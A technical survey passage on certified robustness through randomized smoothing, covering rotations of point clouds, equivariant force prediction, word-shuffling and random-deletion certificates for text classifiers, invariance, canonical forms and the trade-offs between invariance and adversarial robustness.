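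When rotations can be about any axis, an attacker's rotation combined with a random one has a distribution that Chu and colleagues found too complicated for the certificate. They instead certified a grid of rotations with Gaussian noise on the coordinates and bounded how far the cloud can move between neighbouring grid points, much as Li and colleagues did for images. The grid has to cover the direction of the axis as well as the angle, so halving its spacing takes about eight times as many rotations. Drawing the object's orientation uniformly from all possible ones, as with hue, would avoid the calculation.

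Pérez and colleagues also report a radius for rotations about three axes, which averages 0.21 radians (12°) for PointNet. This guarantee has a gap because their smoothed classifier adds the random angles to the attacker's angles and rotates the original cloud once, while a deployed classifier has only the rotated cloud and must rotate it again. The two procedures give the same result for one fixed axis, but not for three axes.

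Random rotations about a fixed axis reduce accuracy only slightly and work with any network. For a half turn, Chu and colleagues' certified accuracy even rose with cloud size, from 73.6% with 16 points to 83.8% with 1,024. DeepG3D, which extends the interval method DeepG to point clouds, loses precision as clouds grow. For rotations of up to 3°, it certified 79.1% with 64 points but only 32.3% with 1,024, while Chu and colleagues reached 90.5% with 1,024 points.

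But a certificate for the angle covers only exact rotations, while the orbit-based certificate covers any rotation combined with any small displacement of the points.

Smoothing over parameters is more useful where the task has no symmetry to build in. Twisting an object about an axis changes its shape, so a designer would hardly want a classifier that ignores twists altogether. Twists about a fixed axis are additive, and Chu and colleagues certified 83.8% for twists of up to 20°, compared with 20.3% for DeepG3D. Tapering, which makes an object narrower towards one end, is harder. It multiplies the width at height z by 1 + θz, and two tapers in a row give

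(1 + θ₁z)(1 + θ₂z) = 1 + (θ₁ + θ₂)z + θ₁θ₂z².

The last term means that no single taper has the same effect, so Chu and colleagues again had to use a grid. They certified 76.5% for tapers of up to 0.2.

### Outputs that turn with the input

A label should stay the same when an object rotates, but many other outputs should change. For example, when a molecule rotates, a network's predictions of the force on each atom must rotate with it. A model with this property is equivariant. Invariance is the special case in which the output does not change.

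The usual definition of robustness fails for such tasks. It demands a nearly constant output, so it would count even a perfect force predictor as fragile. Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann (2023), in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks*, propose a different one. Let x be the clean input, x′ a slightly perturbed version at a distance of at most ε, and g any transformation in the group. The prediction f(x) is robust if

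g⁻¹f(g x′)

never differs from f(x) by more than δ. In words, one perturbs the molecule slightly, turns it, predicts the forces, and turns the forces back. They should then be close to the original prediction.

The test must rotate the forces back by exactly the rotation applied to the molecule. If it could use whichever rotation made the two predictions agree best, a model that rotated its forces the wrong way would also pass.

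For an equivariant model, the new definition reduces to ordinary robustness against small perturbations, because f(g x′) = g f(x′) and so g⁻¹f(g x′) = f(x′). An existing certificate for such a model therefore also covers every transformed version g x′ of the perturbed inputs x′. For example, a certificate for a network that labels the nodes of a graph may allow a certain number of added or deleted edges. If the label the network gives each node doesn't depend on how the nodes are numbered, the certificate also covers every renumbering of the altered graphs, even though renumbering can change a large share of the entries in the adjacency matrix.

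Smoothing preserves equivariance only if both the noise and the rule that combines the predictions are compatible with it. A majority vote over labels meets this condition, but taking the median of each force coordinate separately does not, because the result depends on the orientation of the coordinate axes. The mean rotates with the forces, but its certificate requires known bounds on the outputs. Schuchardt and colleagues use the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the predictions, and this centre also rotates with the forces because a ball has no preferred direction.

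Schuchardt and colleagues tested this on MD17, eight datasets that each contain many configurations of one molecule. The force predictor had average test errors between 0.19 and 0.74 kcal/mol/Å. For perturbations of up to 2 femtometres, the certified change in the forces was on average 2 to 13 times smaller than these errors. A chemical bond is about 100,000 femtometres long, so the certificate covers only tiny measurement errors and errors carried over from earlier steps of a simulation, which is the use they propose for it.

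Predicting how far a handwritten digit has turned is another task of this kind. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) certifies an equivariant image network that predicts this angle, guaranteeing that small changes to the pixels shift the prediction by at most 10°. An earlier certificate, based only on how often the noisy predictions fall into a given range, gave no guarantee for any test image at σ = 0.5 or above. Adding the variance of the predictions and the slope of their average gave mean certified radii of 0.156 at σ = 0.5 and 0.210 at σ = 0.75.

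All of these guarantees require knowing the task's symmetries in advance. Schuchardt and colleagues note that ignoring rotation may suit outlining cell nuclei in a microscope image but not reading digits, where it confuses 6 and 9. Interpolation can also break the exact symmetry of an equivariant design on images, and networks without built-in symmetry are more accurate for some tasks.

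## Text: shuffled and deleted words

Like a point cloud, a text is a list, but the order of its words can carry meaning. Attackers can reorder, insert or delete words, or replace some with synonyms.

Numerical noise does not suit any of these changes. No number added to "good" gives "excellent". *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) points out that the usual norms also require both inputs to have the same length. Norms compare inputs position by position, so inserting one word at the start of a text changes nearly every position. A more natural measure is edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into the other. The random alterations used for smoothing can then be edits too.

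### Shuffling all the words

Suppose the classifier shuffles the words of a text, with every order equally likely. Five different words have 120 orders, each with probability 1/120. If an attacker reorders the text first, exactly one shuffle leads from the attacked text to any given order, so each order still has probability 1/120. The total variation between the two distributions is therefore zero, and the guarantee is constant for every reordering.

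The base classifier learns only which words occur and how often. Sorting the words alphabetically would give the same guarantee without random draws.

How much accuracy a classifier loses by shuffling words depends on the task. "The film was good, not bad" and "The film was bad, not good" contain the same words, so a shuffling classifier calls both positive with the same probability and is right about half the time on average on the two. "The striker scored twice in the final" is recognizable as sports news in any word order.

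In *Text-CRS*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023) measured the loss in accuracy on news topics (AG's News), Amazon product reviews and IMDB film reviews. They tested an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text word by word, and BERT, a larger network pre-trained on a lot of text.

| Network | AG's News | Amazon | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, original order | 91.8% | 89.8% | 86.2% |
| LSTM, all words shuffled | 91.4% | 88.4% | 86.1% |
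| BERT, original order | 93.7% | 94.4% | 91.5% |
| BERT, all words shuffled | 93.4% | 94.3% | 92.0% |

Shuffling lowers accuracy by at most 1.5 points, even for reviews, probably because most reviews contain enough clearly positive or negative words to reveal their sentiment in any order. Ordinary networks are still sensitive to word order. An attack that only reordered words succeeded against an undefended BERT on 95% of the Amazon reviews and 92% of the IMDB reviews it was tried on.

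### Shuffling within groups

Where order matters, the classifier can shuffle words within small groups. With blocks of four consecutive words, "The film was good, not bad" always has "good" in its first block and "The film was bad, not good" always has "bad" there, so the base classifier can tell the two sentences apart. The guarantee is still constant for reorderings within a block, but not when a word moves to another block, because the blocks then contain different words in every draw.

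Zhang and colleagues draw the groups at random and measure an attack by adding up how many places each word moves. Their certified radius is λ(p_A − p_B), where λ grows with the group size and p_A and p_B are the vote shares of the two leading labels (Theorem 2).

The proof assumes that the classifier adds independent uniform noise to each word's position, but in a real shuffle no two words can land in the same place. With fixed blocks of 20 words and a nearly unanimous vote, the formula would certify a swap of two neighbouring words across a block border, which moves them two places in total. That swap could still change the base classifier's answer in every draw if the classifier checks which block one of the words is in. Random groups have no fixed borders, but they also need a proof for actual shuffles.

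For a full shuffle, the formula understates the guarantee. Its radius never exceeds the number of words, so for a 100-word text it excludes swapping the first and last words, which moves them 198 places in total. Yet the guarantee holds for this swap and every other reordering, and Zhang and colleagues use this fact in their proof for combined edits.

### A distribution for each kind of edit

*Text-CRS* uses a different random alteration for each of the four edits. The table lists certified accuracies for BERT, with the full shuffle for reordering and the lowest noise level for the other three edits.

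| Attacker's edit | Random alteration | AG's News | Amazon | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | Synonyms, close ones more often | 92.8% | 93.6% | 89.6% |
| Reordering | Full shuffle | 94.4% | 93.8% | 91.8% |
| Insertion | Full shuffle, Gaussian noise on embeddings | 93.6% | 94.4% | 90.8% |
| Deletion | Full shuffle, each word blanked with probability 0.3 | 94.6% | 93.8% | 91.4% |

These figures appear to count every correctly labelled text that has a certificate, however small its radius. They come from 500 texts per dataset, which may explain why some exceed the undefended network's accuracy on the full test set.

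SAFER, an earlier method, drew every synonym with equal probability. Zhang and colleagues use a distribution that falls in steps as the synonyms become less similar. It replaces "good" with "excellent" more often than with "admirable", which is further in meaning. With the same synonym lists and BERT, SAFER certified 92.0%, 90.2% and 86.4% on the three datasets, one to three points less than the new distribution. *CluCERT* (2025) also smooths by replacing random words with similar ones.

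The synonym certificate seems to have the same gap as the image methods that choose their noise based on the clean input. The proof assumes that after an attacker replaces "good" with "excellent", the classifier still draws its random replacement from the list for "good". In practice it would draw from the list for "excellent", which has different members in a different order.

For insertions, the classifier adds Gaussian noise to the words' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent them in the network. The resulting radius is a distance between embeddings, so it is hard to tell which insertions it covers. For BERT, a radius of 2 covers about 53% of random insertions chosen from a word's five nearest neighbours, but only 11% of those chosen from the nearest 50. An attacker can insert words that are much further away.

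Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) left *Text-CRS* out of their comparison in *CERT-ED* because, they argue, it gives no edit-distance guarantee for texts of more than two words. A full shuffle accounts for the change in word positions that an insertion causes, but an arbitrary new word can still fall outside the embedding radius.

### Deleting words at random

*RS-Del* uses a simpler alteration that covers arbitrary insertions. The classifier deletes each word independently with probability q and passes what remains, in its original order, to the base classifier. The guarantee against k inserted words follows in three steps:

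1. The classifier deletes all k inserted words with probability qᵏ.
2. The fate of the inserted words has no influence on that of the original words. Whenever all the inserted words vanish, the base classifier therefore receives an ordinary random remnant of the original text.
3. The insertion can matter only in the other draws, which have probability 1 − qᵏ. The total variation, and with it the loss of accuracy, is at most 1 − qᵏ.

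If the attacker deletes words, the same argument applies with the two texts swapped. For a replaced word, the classifier can make the same random decision about the old word in one text and the new word in the other, so it deletes both with probability q. Any k edits therefore lower the classifier's score by at most 1 − qᵏ, even though the classifier only deletes words. This bound is concave in k, so it also limits the average drop in score when k is the average number of edits.

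With q = 0.9, one edit can lower accuracy by up to 10 percentage points, and five edits by up to 41. The same bound certifies individual inputs: a label with vote share p keeps its majority after k edits as long as p − (1 − qᵏ) is above one half. The last column of the table shows the most edits that can be certified, even with a unanimous vote.

| Deletion rate q | Words left of 200 | Loss for one edit | Loss for five edits | Most edits certified |
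|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 40 | 20 points | 67 points | 3 |
| 0.90 | 20 | 10 points | 41 points | 6 |
| 0.95 | 10 | 5 points | 23 points | 13 |
| 0.99 | 2 | 1 point | 5 points | 68 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0 points | 0 points | no limit |

The loss disappears only when the classifier deletes every word. It then gives all texts the same answer.

*RS-Del* also derives separate radii for attackers who can make only certain kinds of edits. If the attacker can only delete words, the calculation is the same as for exponential noise on blur, except that the attack keeps a share qᵏ of the draws. With q = 0.9 and a vote share of 99%, this certifies up to 37 deleted words, compared with six inserted words.

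The argument also improves on the deletion formula in *Text-CRS*. For a news text of 43 words, a rate of 0.7 and a vote share of 99%, that formula certifies at most one deleted word, while the calculation above certifies ten with the same noise.

*CERT-ED* applies random deletion to text, using RoBERTa, a network similar to BERT. At a deletion rate of 0.9, half of the e-mails in the SpamAssassin spam dataset had a certified radius of six edits, the most this rate allows, and accuracy fell only from 98.0% to 97.8%. On IMDB reviews of about the same length, accuracy fell from 93.5% to 88.3% and the median radius was two edits. The paper suggests that a review's verdict may depend on a single word, such as "not". Unlike deletion, shuffling would have kept that word.

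Edit distance doesn't measure meaning, so a certificate can cover texts that should have different labels. *RS-Del* gives the example of "He loves cat" and "He hates cat", which differ by one word. If a sentiment classifier is certified against one edit to either sentence, it must give both the same label, and one of them will be wrong.

### Why one deletion rate does not suit every text

Longer inputs tolerate more deletion. Huang and colleagues first tested the method on malware detection, where the inputs are program files and each edit changes a single byte. On one dataset, deleting 99.5% of all bytes lowered accuracy only from 98.9% to 96.5%, and the median certified radius was 137 bytes, about 0.06% of a typical file.

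A deletion rate that works for long texts can remove too much of short ones. At q = 0.9, a 400-word review keeps 40 words on average, while a ten-word comment keeps one and loses every word in 35% of draws. A higher rate could work for the review and give it a larger certified radius, but fixing the rate at 0.9 limits both texts to a radius of six edits.

Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, let the rate grow with the number of words n:

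q(n) = max(q_min, 1 − m/n).

The classifier thus keeps about m words on average from any text above a certain length. For IMDB, the paper sets q_min to 0.9 and m to 23. A review of 230 words then has a deletion rate of 0.9 and one of 460 words a rate of 0.95, which raises the limit from six edits to about 13. Shorter reviews keep the rate of 0.9, because a lower one could leave them with no certificate, so the method does not make them easier to classify.

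### A certificate for two different rates

An attacker who inserts or deletes words now also changes the deletion rate. Inserting five words into the 460-word review raises the rate from 95.00% to 95.05%. This small change would invalidate the earlier proof, so *AdaptDel* compares the two texts through their longest common subsequence, the longest text that both can be reduced to by deleting words. For "the plot is very good" and "the plot is not good", it is "the plot is good".

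1. Consider the draws that delete every word outside the common subsequence. Each such draw from the original text has a counterpart from the attacked text that leaves exactly the same words, so the base classifier gives both the same label.
2. If j words of the original lie outside the subsequence, these draws have probability qʲ. In the worst case, label A wins in all the other draws, which leaves it with a share of at least p − 1 + qʲ among the matched ones.
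3. The new rate changes the probability of each matched draw by a factor that depends only on how many words remain. If the rate rises, draws that keep many words become relatively rarer, and if it falls, draws that keep few words do.
4. The worst base classifier gives label A to the draws whose probability falls most, or rises least. The proof adds draws in this order until they account for the share from step 2, then adds up their probabilities under the new rate.

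The last step resembles the worst-region argument for images, but it sorts individual deletion patterns. Sorting the resulting texts would be intractable, because many patterns can produce the same text. The proof accounts for these duplicates, which makes its bound slightly looser.

A similar bound limits how much the runner-up can gain. Because the deletion rate depends only on the text's length, both bounds depend only on how many words the attacker inserts, deletes and replaces. The program tries every combination of these counts for one edit, then two, and so on until a combination could change the label. The certificate thus accounts for the deletion rate the classifier uses on the attacked text.

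### What the variable rate gains

The paper compares this method with a fixed rate of 0.9 on four datasets: Yelp reviews with one to five stars, IMDB reviews, SpamAssassin e-mails, and LUN (reliable and unreliable news articles). A second version, AdaptDel+, divides the texts into length ranges and searches for the best number of words to keep in each.

| Dataset (average words) | Accuracy: fixed, AdaptDel, AdaptDel+ | Average radius: fixed, AdaptDel, AdaptDel+ |
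|---|---|---|
| Yelp (134) | 58.6%, 57.0%, 56.2% | 0.75, 0.99, 0.77 |
| IMDB (231) | 88.3%, 88.0%, 88.1% | 2.35, 2.86, 2.77 |
| SpamAssassin (228) | 97.8%, 97.7%, 96.9% | 5.03, 6.25, 12.35 |
| LUN (270) | 98.2%, 97.9%, 95.1% | 4.94, 5.65, 10.69 |

AdaptDel increases the average radius by 14% to 32% and lowers accuracy by at most 1.6 points. On Yelp, the radius grows most for the longest quarter of reviews, as expected.

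The much larger gains of AdaptDel+ on the last two datasets are harder to attribute to the variable rate. A fixed rate of 0.9 cannot certify more than six edits, and the average radius on SpamAssassin was already five. Raising the minimum rate of plain AdaptDel to 0.95 gave an average radius of 11.6 on that dataset, nearly as large as the search achieved, with 97.7% accuracy. Most of the gain seems to come from deleting more words, which a higher fixed rate would also do.

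*AdaptDel* also reports that the median certificate covers up to 30 orders of magnitude more texts. This amounts to only about five more edits, because with a vocabulary of about 50,000 words and more than 200 places to put them, each additional edit multiplies the number of possible texts by millions.

Deletion also saves computation, because the base classifier reads shorter texts. Certifying one LUN article took 4.8 seconds with a fixed deletion rate, 3.2 with AdaptDel and 2.2 with AdaptDel+. RanMASK, an older method that replaces words with a placeholder and certifies robustness only to word substitutions, took 14.6 seconds.

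AdaptDel's variable rate brought no clear benefit against actual attacks. On 200 IMDB reviews, under an attack that replaces important words with synonyms, AdaptDel had 48.5% accuracy and the fixed rate had 53.0%, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. A network trained on perturbed embeddings, without smoothing, fell to 10.0%.

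## When the guarantee stops depending on the size of the change

Smoothing with uniform hue rotations, a randomly chosen colour channel or fully shuffled words gives a guarantee that does not depend on the size of the change, unlike smoothing with brightness noise, blur or random deletion. One condition on the smoothing distribution separates these cases, and checking it requires no knowledge of the base classifier.

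### One smoothing distribution per orbit

For an input x, the base classifier receives altered copies of x drawn from a distribution S(x). The guarantee is constant for every base classifier exactly when all inputs on the same orbit have the same S.

Suppose x and x′ lie on the same orbit and S(x) = S(x′). The base classifier then receives inputs from the same distribution in both cases, so it returns each label with the same probability. The total variation between S(x) and S(x′) is zero, and so is the loss bound ψ of Kumar and colleagues, for a shift of any size.

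If S(x) and S(x′) differ, some event A has probability a under S(x) and a lower probability a′ under S(x′). Suppose a base classifier labels every copy in A correctly and all others incorrectly. An attacker who turns x into x′ then lowers the classifier's expected score from a to a′. With the best choice of A, this drop equals the total variation distance between S(x) and S(x′), so no smaller bound on the drop can hold for every base classifier.

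The problem remains when we take a vote. Suppose there are only two labels, and let m be the average of a and a′. If a base classifier returns the correct label with probability 1 − m/2 inside A and ½ − m/2 outside A, that label gets more than half the votes for x but less than half for x′.

Both counterexamples are worst cases. A particular network may be insensitive to the difference between S(x) and S(x′), but then the guarantee is constant because of the network, not the smoothing.

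### A uniform draw over the group

One way to meet the condition is to draw the random transformation uniformly from the whole group. If an attacker applies h and the classifier then applies a random g, the base classifier receives x transformed by gh. All inputs on the orbit share one smoothing distribution if gh has the same distribution as g for every h. This argument only requires the transformations to form a group, whereas Kumar and colleagues' proof requires their parameters to add when the transformations are combined.

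Alfréd Haar generalised this idea of evenness in 1933. The Haar measure assigns a volume to each set of transformations, and combining every member of the set with the same transformation does not change that volume. On the colour wheel, the volume of an arc is its length. In a finite group, such as the reorderings of a text, the volume of a set is the number of its members.

If a group has finite total volume, dividing volumes by that total gives a probability distribution. This is possible for compact groups, which, roughly, do not stretch to infinity in any direction. Dym, Lawrence and Siegel (2024), in *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization*, note that a compact group has exactly one such distribution.

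Drawing each parameter uniformly does not always produce an invariant distribution. For rotations in three dimensions, three independent uniform angles favour some orientations over others. A correct method fills a 3 × 3 matrix with independent Gaussian numbers, then adjusts the columns one after another until they are perpendicular and have length 1. If the result is a mirror image, the method changes the sign of one column. This works because rotating Gaussian noise does not change its distribution. A point cloud classifier smoothed with rotations drawn this way would have a constant guarantee against rotation about any axis.

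### Why a line has no uniform distribution

Brightness changes form a group too, but their parameter can be any real number, and no probability distribution on the real line stays the same under every shift. If one did, every interval between consecutive integers would have the same probability c. If c were zero, the whole line would have probability zero instead of 1. If c were positive, enough of these intervals together would have a probability above 1.

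The proof also covers contrast, gamma correction and scaling, because the logarithms of their factors can be any real number.

As Gaussian noise gets wider, it approaches a uniform draw but never becomes one. For a shift ε much smaller than the standard deviation σ, the permitted loss is about 0.4ε/σ, so keeping it below one percentage point takes a σ of about 40ε. A large enough σ therefore makes the guarantee almost constant up to any chosen limit on the attacker's change. But for any fixed σ, a shift of 5.2σ raises the permitted loss to 99 percentage points.

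A group is called amenable if its noise can get arbitrarily close to uniform in this way. Amenable groups include every group in which the order of the transformations makes no difference, and also the group that combines brightness and contrast changes. The group of all stretches, shears and rotations of a three-dimensional point cloud is not amenable, so for some range of these distortions, the worst-case loss stays above a fixed level however wide the noise is.

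### Removing the change with a canonical form

Mapping each input to a canonical form, such as a standard position for a point cloud, makes the guarantee constant without any noise, even for non-compact groups.

For brightness and contrast, it is enough to subtract the image's mean and divide by its standard deviation. If the image x has mean m and standard deviation s, then e^k(x + b) has mean e^k(m + b) and standard deviation e^k s. Standardizing it gives

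(e^k(x + b) − e^k(m + b)) / (e^k s) = (x − m)/s,

in which neither k nor b appears. The only images this fails for are those of a single flat colour, where s is zero.

For example, pixels of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 standardize to −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Adding 0.1 and multiplying by 1.5 turns the original pixels into 0.45, 0.75 and 1.05, which standardize to the same three numbers. But saving the changed image in an ordinary file clips 1.05 to 1, which moves the image off its orbit, so it standardizes to −1.26, 0.07 and 1.19 instead.

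Rounding sets another limit. In a file with 256 levels, the typical rounding error is about 0.001. If an attacker lowers the contrast until the standard deviation is 0.01, dividing by that deviation magnifies the errors to about 11% of the image's spread.

Canonical forms can also make a classifier more sensitive to other changes. Suppose a list of points is sorted by first coordinate. If two points have nearly equal first coordinates, a tiny movement can swap them and give the base classifier a very different list. Dym and colleagues prove that every canonical form for reorderings of points with two or more coordinates has such jumps. They prove the same for rotations, unless there are fewer points than dimensions.

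Whole-number shifts on a line illustrate the method of proof. Under these shifts, 0.3, 1.3 and 2.3 share an orbit, and the orbits form a circle because moving from 0 to 1 leads back to the starting orbit. The value of a continuous canonical form would have to rise by 1 during this move, but it would also have to return to its starting value, so no such form exists.

The theorem for rotations also applies to hue. If each pixel is represented by an arrow whose direction is the hue and whose length is the saturation, a hue shift turns all the arrows by the same angle. Every rule for choosing a canonical hue is therefore discontinuous at some pictures. Drawing the hue shift uniformly avoids this, because averaging a continuous function over all hue shifts keeps it continuous.

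Dym and colleagues propose a compromise that averages over several versions of the input and reduces a version's weight to zero before that version can jump. For rotations of 1,024 points, their construction needs up to 1,024 versions in two dimensions and about a million in three. For other groups, *A Canonicalization Perspective on Invariant and Equivariant Learning* (2024) points out that some inputs have no single canonical form if the form must also respect another symmetry, and that canonical forms of graphs are hard to compute.

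One can also combine a canonical form with a random draw. For stretches and shears of a point cloud, the classifier can centre the cloud and rescale it so that its points spread out equally in all directions. Two distorted versions of the same cloud then differ only by a rotation or reflection. Rotations and reflections form a compact group, so applying one drawn uniformly at random removes the remaining difference.

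### Why pixel noise cannot do the same

Adding a separate arbitrary number to each colour value also defines a group, and it has a continuous canonical form, which maps every picture to a black one. Adding x′ − x turns any picture x into any other picture x′, so all pictures lie on a single orbit, and an invariant classifier must give them all the same label. Its accuracy is 10% on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on ImageNet, because the classes in each test set are equally large.

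Even if the total variation were zero only for additions below some tiny size, S would be the same for all pictures. Any picture can become any other in a series of steps that small, and S would stay the same at each step.

This argument also gives a minimum loss for smoothing that does use its input. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a change of ℓ2 norm 19 replaces the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple. For a classifier to label both pictures correctly 90% of the time, the total variation distance between their smoothing distributions must be at least 0.8. If we divide the change into 19 steps of norm 1, the distances for the steps must add up to at least 0.8, so at least one of them is 0.042 or more. Any such smoothing must therefore allow a loss of at least 4.2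 percentage points for some change of norm 1.

A hue shift moves a CIFAR-10 picture along a closed curve in a space of 3,072 dimensions, so it preserves almost everything that distinguishes one picture from another. An invariant classifier gives every input on an orbit the same label, so the best accuracy it can reach is the share of the most common label on each orbit, averaged over the orbits. Constant guarantees are therefore useful for groups whose orbits rarely contain inputs with different labels.

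### What "trivial" can mean

With uniform hue noise, the calculation is trivial because ψ is zero, but the guarantee still depends on a measurement. Kumar and colleagues certified 87.9%, and a worse network would have produced a lower figure. Calling constant guarantees trivial, as people sometimes do, can therefore be misleading.

A guarantee can also be constant because it is vacuous. When interpolation raises the total variation between rotated copies to 1, the certified accuracy is 0% for every rotation, regardless of the network. A per-input certificate can be vacuous even when its radius is infinite. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier that favours the same class with probability 0.75 for every input, and so has a certificate for every input but almost no accuracy.

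In other cases, the guarantee is valid but the smoothing is redundant. For example, if the base classifier already standardizes brightness and contrast, smoothing with random brightness changes adds no protection. Noise can still help against other changes, as it does for point clouds.

To tell which of these cases applies, one needs to know not only the certified accuracy but also the base classifier's accuracy without smoothing, on both original and transformed inputs.

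### When the label should change

A constant guarantee is harmful if the correct label changes along the orbit. For example, a half turn makes a 6 into a 9, and a hue shift can turn a red traffic light green. An invariant classifier gives both versions the same label, so it gets at least one wrong.

*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) introduced the term "invariance-based adversarial example" for an input altered so that its true label changes but the network's response stays the same. It reports that one can change the class-specific content of almost any image without changing the network's activations. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) found that networks trained to resist small pixel changes were more vulnerable to such examples than undefended networks.

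Tramèr and colleagues tested this on MNIST digits. For each image, their program looked for a similar training image of another class, shifted and rotated it to match, and changed the original's pixels towards it, each within a fixed limit. They also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the labels for an image were the same new digit.

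With changes of up to 0.4 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, the program succeeded for 37% of images and the hand-made edits for 88%. One network was proven to keep the correct label for 87% of test images under any change of this size. It kept the original label for 96% of the program's images, but it agreed with the people on only 63% of those images and 12% of the hand-made ones. The proof was correct, but the changes it covered included some that turn one digit into another.

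Undefended networks did better on such images. With changes of up to 0.3, an undefended network agreed with the new human label on 33% of the successful examples, while a network trained to resist changes of that size agreed on none. Only about a fifth of the program's attempts succeeded at this size, so these percentages come from few images. But Tramèr and colleagues also trained a series of networks against changes of different sizes, and those trained against larger changes agreed with people less often.

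Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal the problem, because MNIST digits are centred and upright and the test set contains few ambiguous shapes. A network can therefore rely on features that predict the label in this dataset but have little to do with the digit's shape. The number of bright pixels, for example, helps to identify an 8 even after large changes to the image. Training on shifted and rotated digits brought the networks closer to human judgement, though those trained against large changes still did worse than an undefended network.

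*On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports relatively high robustness to both kinds of attack when a network trains on them at the same time, but not when it trains on one after the other. This training needs human-labeled examples, because the paper found that the earlier automatic method assigned wrong labels.

### Resisting rotations and pixel changes at once

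Even when the invariance is correct, training for it can weaken protection against other changes. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) explains this conflict with a simple model, in which one strong feature survives pixel noise and many weak ones do not. A shift of up to three pixels in each direction can move the strong feature to any of 49 positions and hide it among the weak ones. A classifier that relies on the strong feature is vulnerable to these shifts, while one that ignores all 49 positions has to rely on weak features, which small changes to many pixels can reverse.

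Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues, in *Can we have it all?*, prove a trade-off in a related model. If the strong feature is right 60% of the time, a classifier that correctly classifies 97% of rotated inputs can correctly classify at most 35% of attacked ones. They also trained an ordinary image network on CIFAR-10 in several ways. The attack in the table changes each colour value by up to 8 grey levels, and the rotations use random angles between 0° and 360°.

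| Training | No change | Pixel attack | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.9% | 0.1% | 34.0% |
| Rotated images | 85.0% | 0.0% | 83.8% |
| Attacked images | 80.1% | 44.9% | 33.1% |
| Rotated and attacked images | 54.6% | 32.8% | 53.7% |
| Rotated images, then both with rising difficulty | 66.6% | 37.2% | 63.0% |

Adding rotations to the training on attacked images raised accuracy on rotated images by 21 points, but lowered accuracy under attack by 12 points and accuracy on ordinary images by 25. Gradually increasing the range of angles and the strength of the attack recovered part of both losses. Training for one goal and then the other failed because the network lost the protection it had learned first.

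These results don't prove that invariance itself causes the loss. The network had to learn rotations from examples, which may have used up capacity that would otherwise have helped it resist attacks. Schuchardt and Günnemann note that two earlier studies of the trade-off did not examine models that are invariant by design. Kamath and colleagues did test networks with built-in rotational structure, and these also became easier to attack as the training rotations grew, but they needed rotated training images to come close to full invariance. Wang and colleagues compared architectures instead of amounts of rotation training and found that built-in symmetry improved accuracy under attack.

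Kamath and colleagues point out that if a network is exactly invariant, rotating the images does not change how successful the strongest pixel attack is. A uniform random draw does not guarantee this. It usually requires a base classifier trained on the whole group, and that kind of training lowered pixel robustness in their experiments.

### Choosing the range before the noise

The usual reply to the objection about wrong labels is that the designer must first decide which changes preserve the label. Tramèr and colleagues call for a more careful choice of limits, but they prove that no simple rule can make the choice perfectly. If a distance always placed inputs with the same label closer together than inputs with different labels, one could classify any input by finding its nearest labelled example. Constructing such a distance is therefore as hard as solving the original task.

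People can often set a sensible range for hue or rotation by looking at examples, but a limited range rules out an exactly constant smoothing distribution. Suppose turns of up to 15° preserve a digit and the total variation is zero for all of them. Twelve 15° turns make 180°, so the total variation is also zero for the turn that makes a 6 into a 9. The designer can choose a smaller group of transformations that preserves every label, such as reorderings within blocks of words. Otherwise, the guarantee has to weaken as the change grows.

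A guarantee that weakens as the change grows can still cover the whole permitted range. Suppose the red and amber of a traffic light are 40° apart on the colour wheel, and a base classifier chooses whichever is nearer. Uniform hue noise of up to 20° in either direction never moves a clean lamp past the midpoint, so the vote is unanimous and the formula for uniform noise certifies every hue shift below 20°. A larger certificate would be wrong, because a red lamp shifted past the midpoint looks more like an amber one.

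The distributional certificate is much weaker here because it doesn't use the unanimous votes. It allows a loss of 25 percentage points for an average shift of 10°.

### Certificates and security

Cullen and colleagues argue that a suitable range still doesn't make a certified model secure. In their view, a certificate bounds the distance to the nearest input with a different label, and that input need not be an attacked one. An attacked image can also have a certificate for its wrong label. A user who doesn't know where an image came from therefore cannot tell from the certificate whether the prediction is correct or whether somebody has altered the image.

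This is true of a deployed classifier, but invariant smoothing resolves part of the objection. If an attacker changes only the hue, the received image and its original have the same smoothing distribution and therefore the same winning label, so the user doesn't need to know how large the change was. With pixel noise, the same conclusion holds only if the attacker's limit is smaller than the certified radius, and Cullen and colleagues accept that the prediction stays the same in that case. The certificate doesn't show in either case that the original's label was right.

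A distributional certificate concerns correctness, but only on average. It applies to a deployed model only if the images the model receives resemble those used for the measurement.

Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates can help attackers by revealing where no successful attack exists, which narrows the search. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. Under invariant smoothing, the certificate is the same along the whole orbit, so it can't help an attacker find a better hue, though it could still guide a search among pixel changes.

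Their objection about mismatched threats is harder to answer, because an attacker needs only one kind of change that the certificate doesn't cover. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 covers simultaneous changes to all colour values only up to 2.3 grey levels each, less than a third of the size used by the attack in Kamath and colleagues' table.

Cullen and colleagues consider the reply that partial protection is better than none. They answer that the word "guarantee" may lead users to neglect other safeguards, which would make certificates security theatre. Their evidence is indirect, since they cite research on how people understand privacy guarantees but no study in which users of certified models took greater risks. Their argument is therefore a stronger reason to state exactly what a certificate covers than to do without one.

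Constant guarantees need this care most, because "any hue shift" is easily mistaken for "any change of colour".
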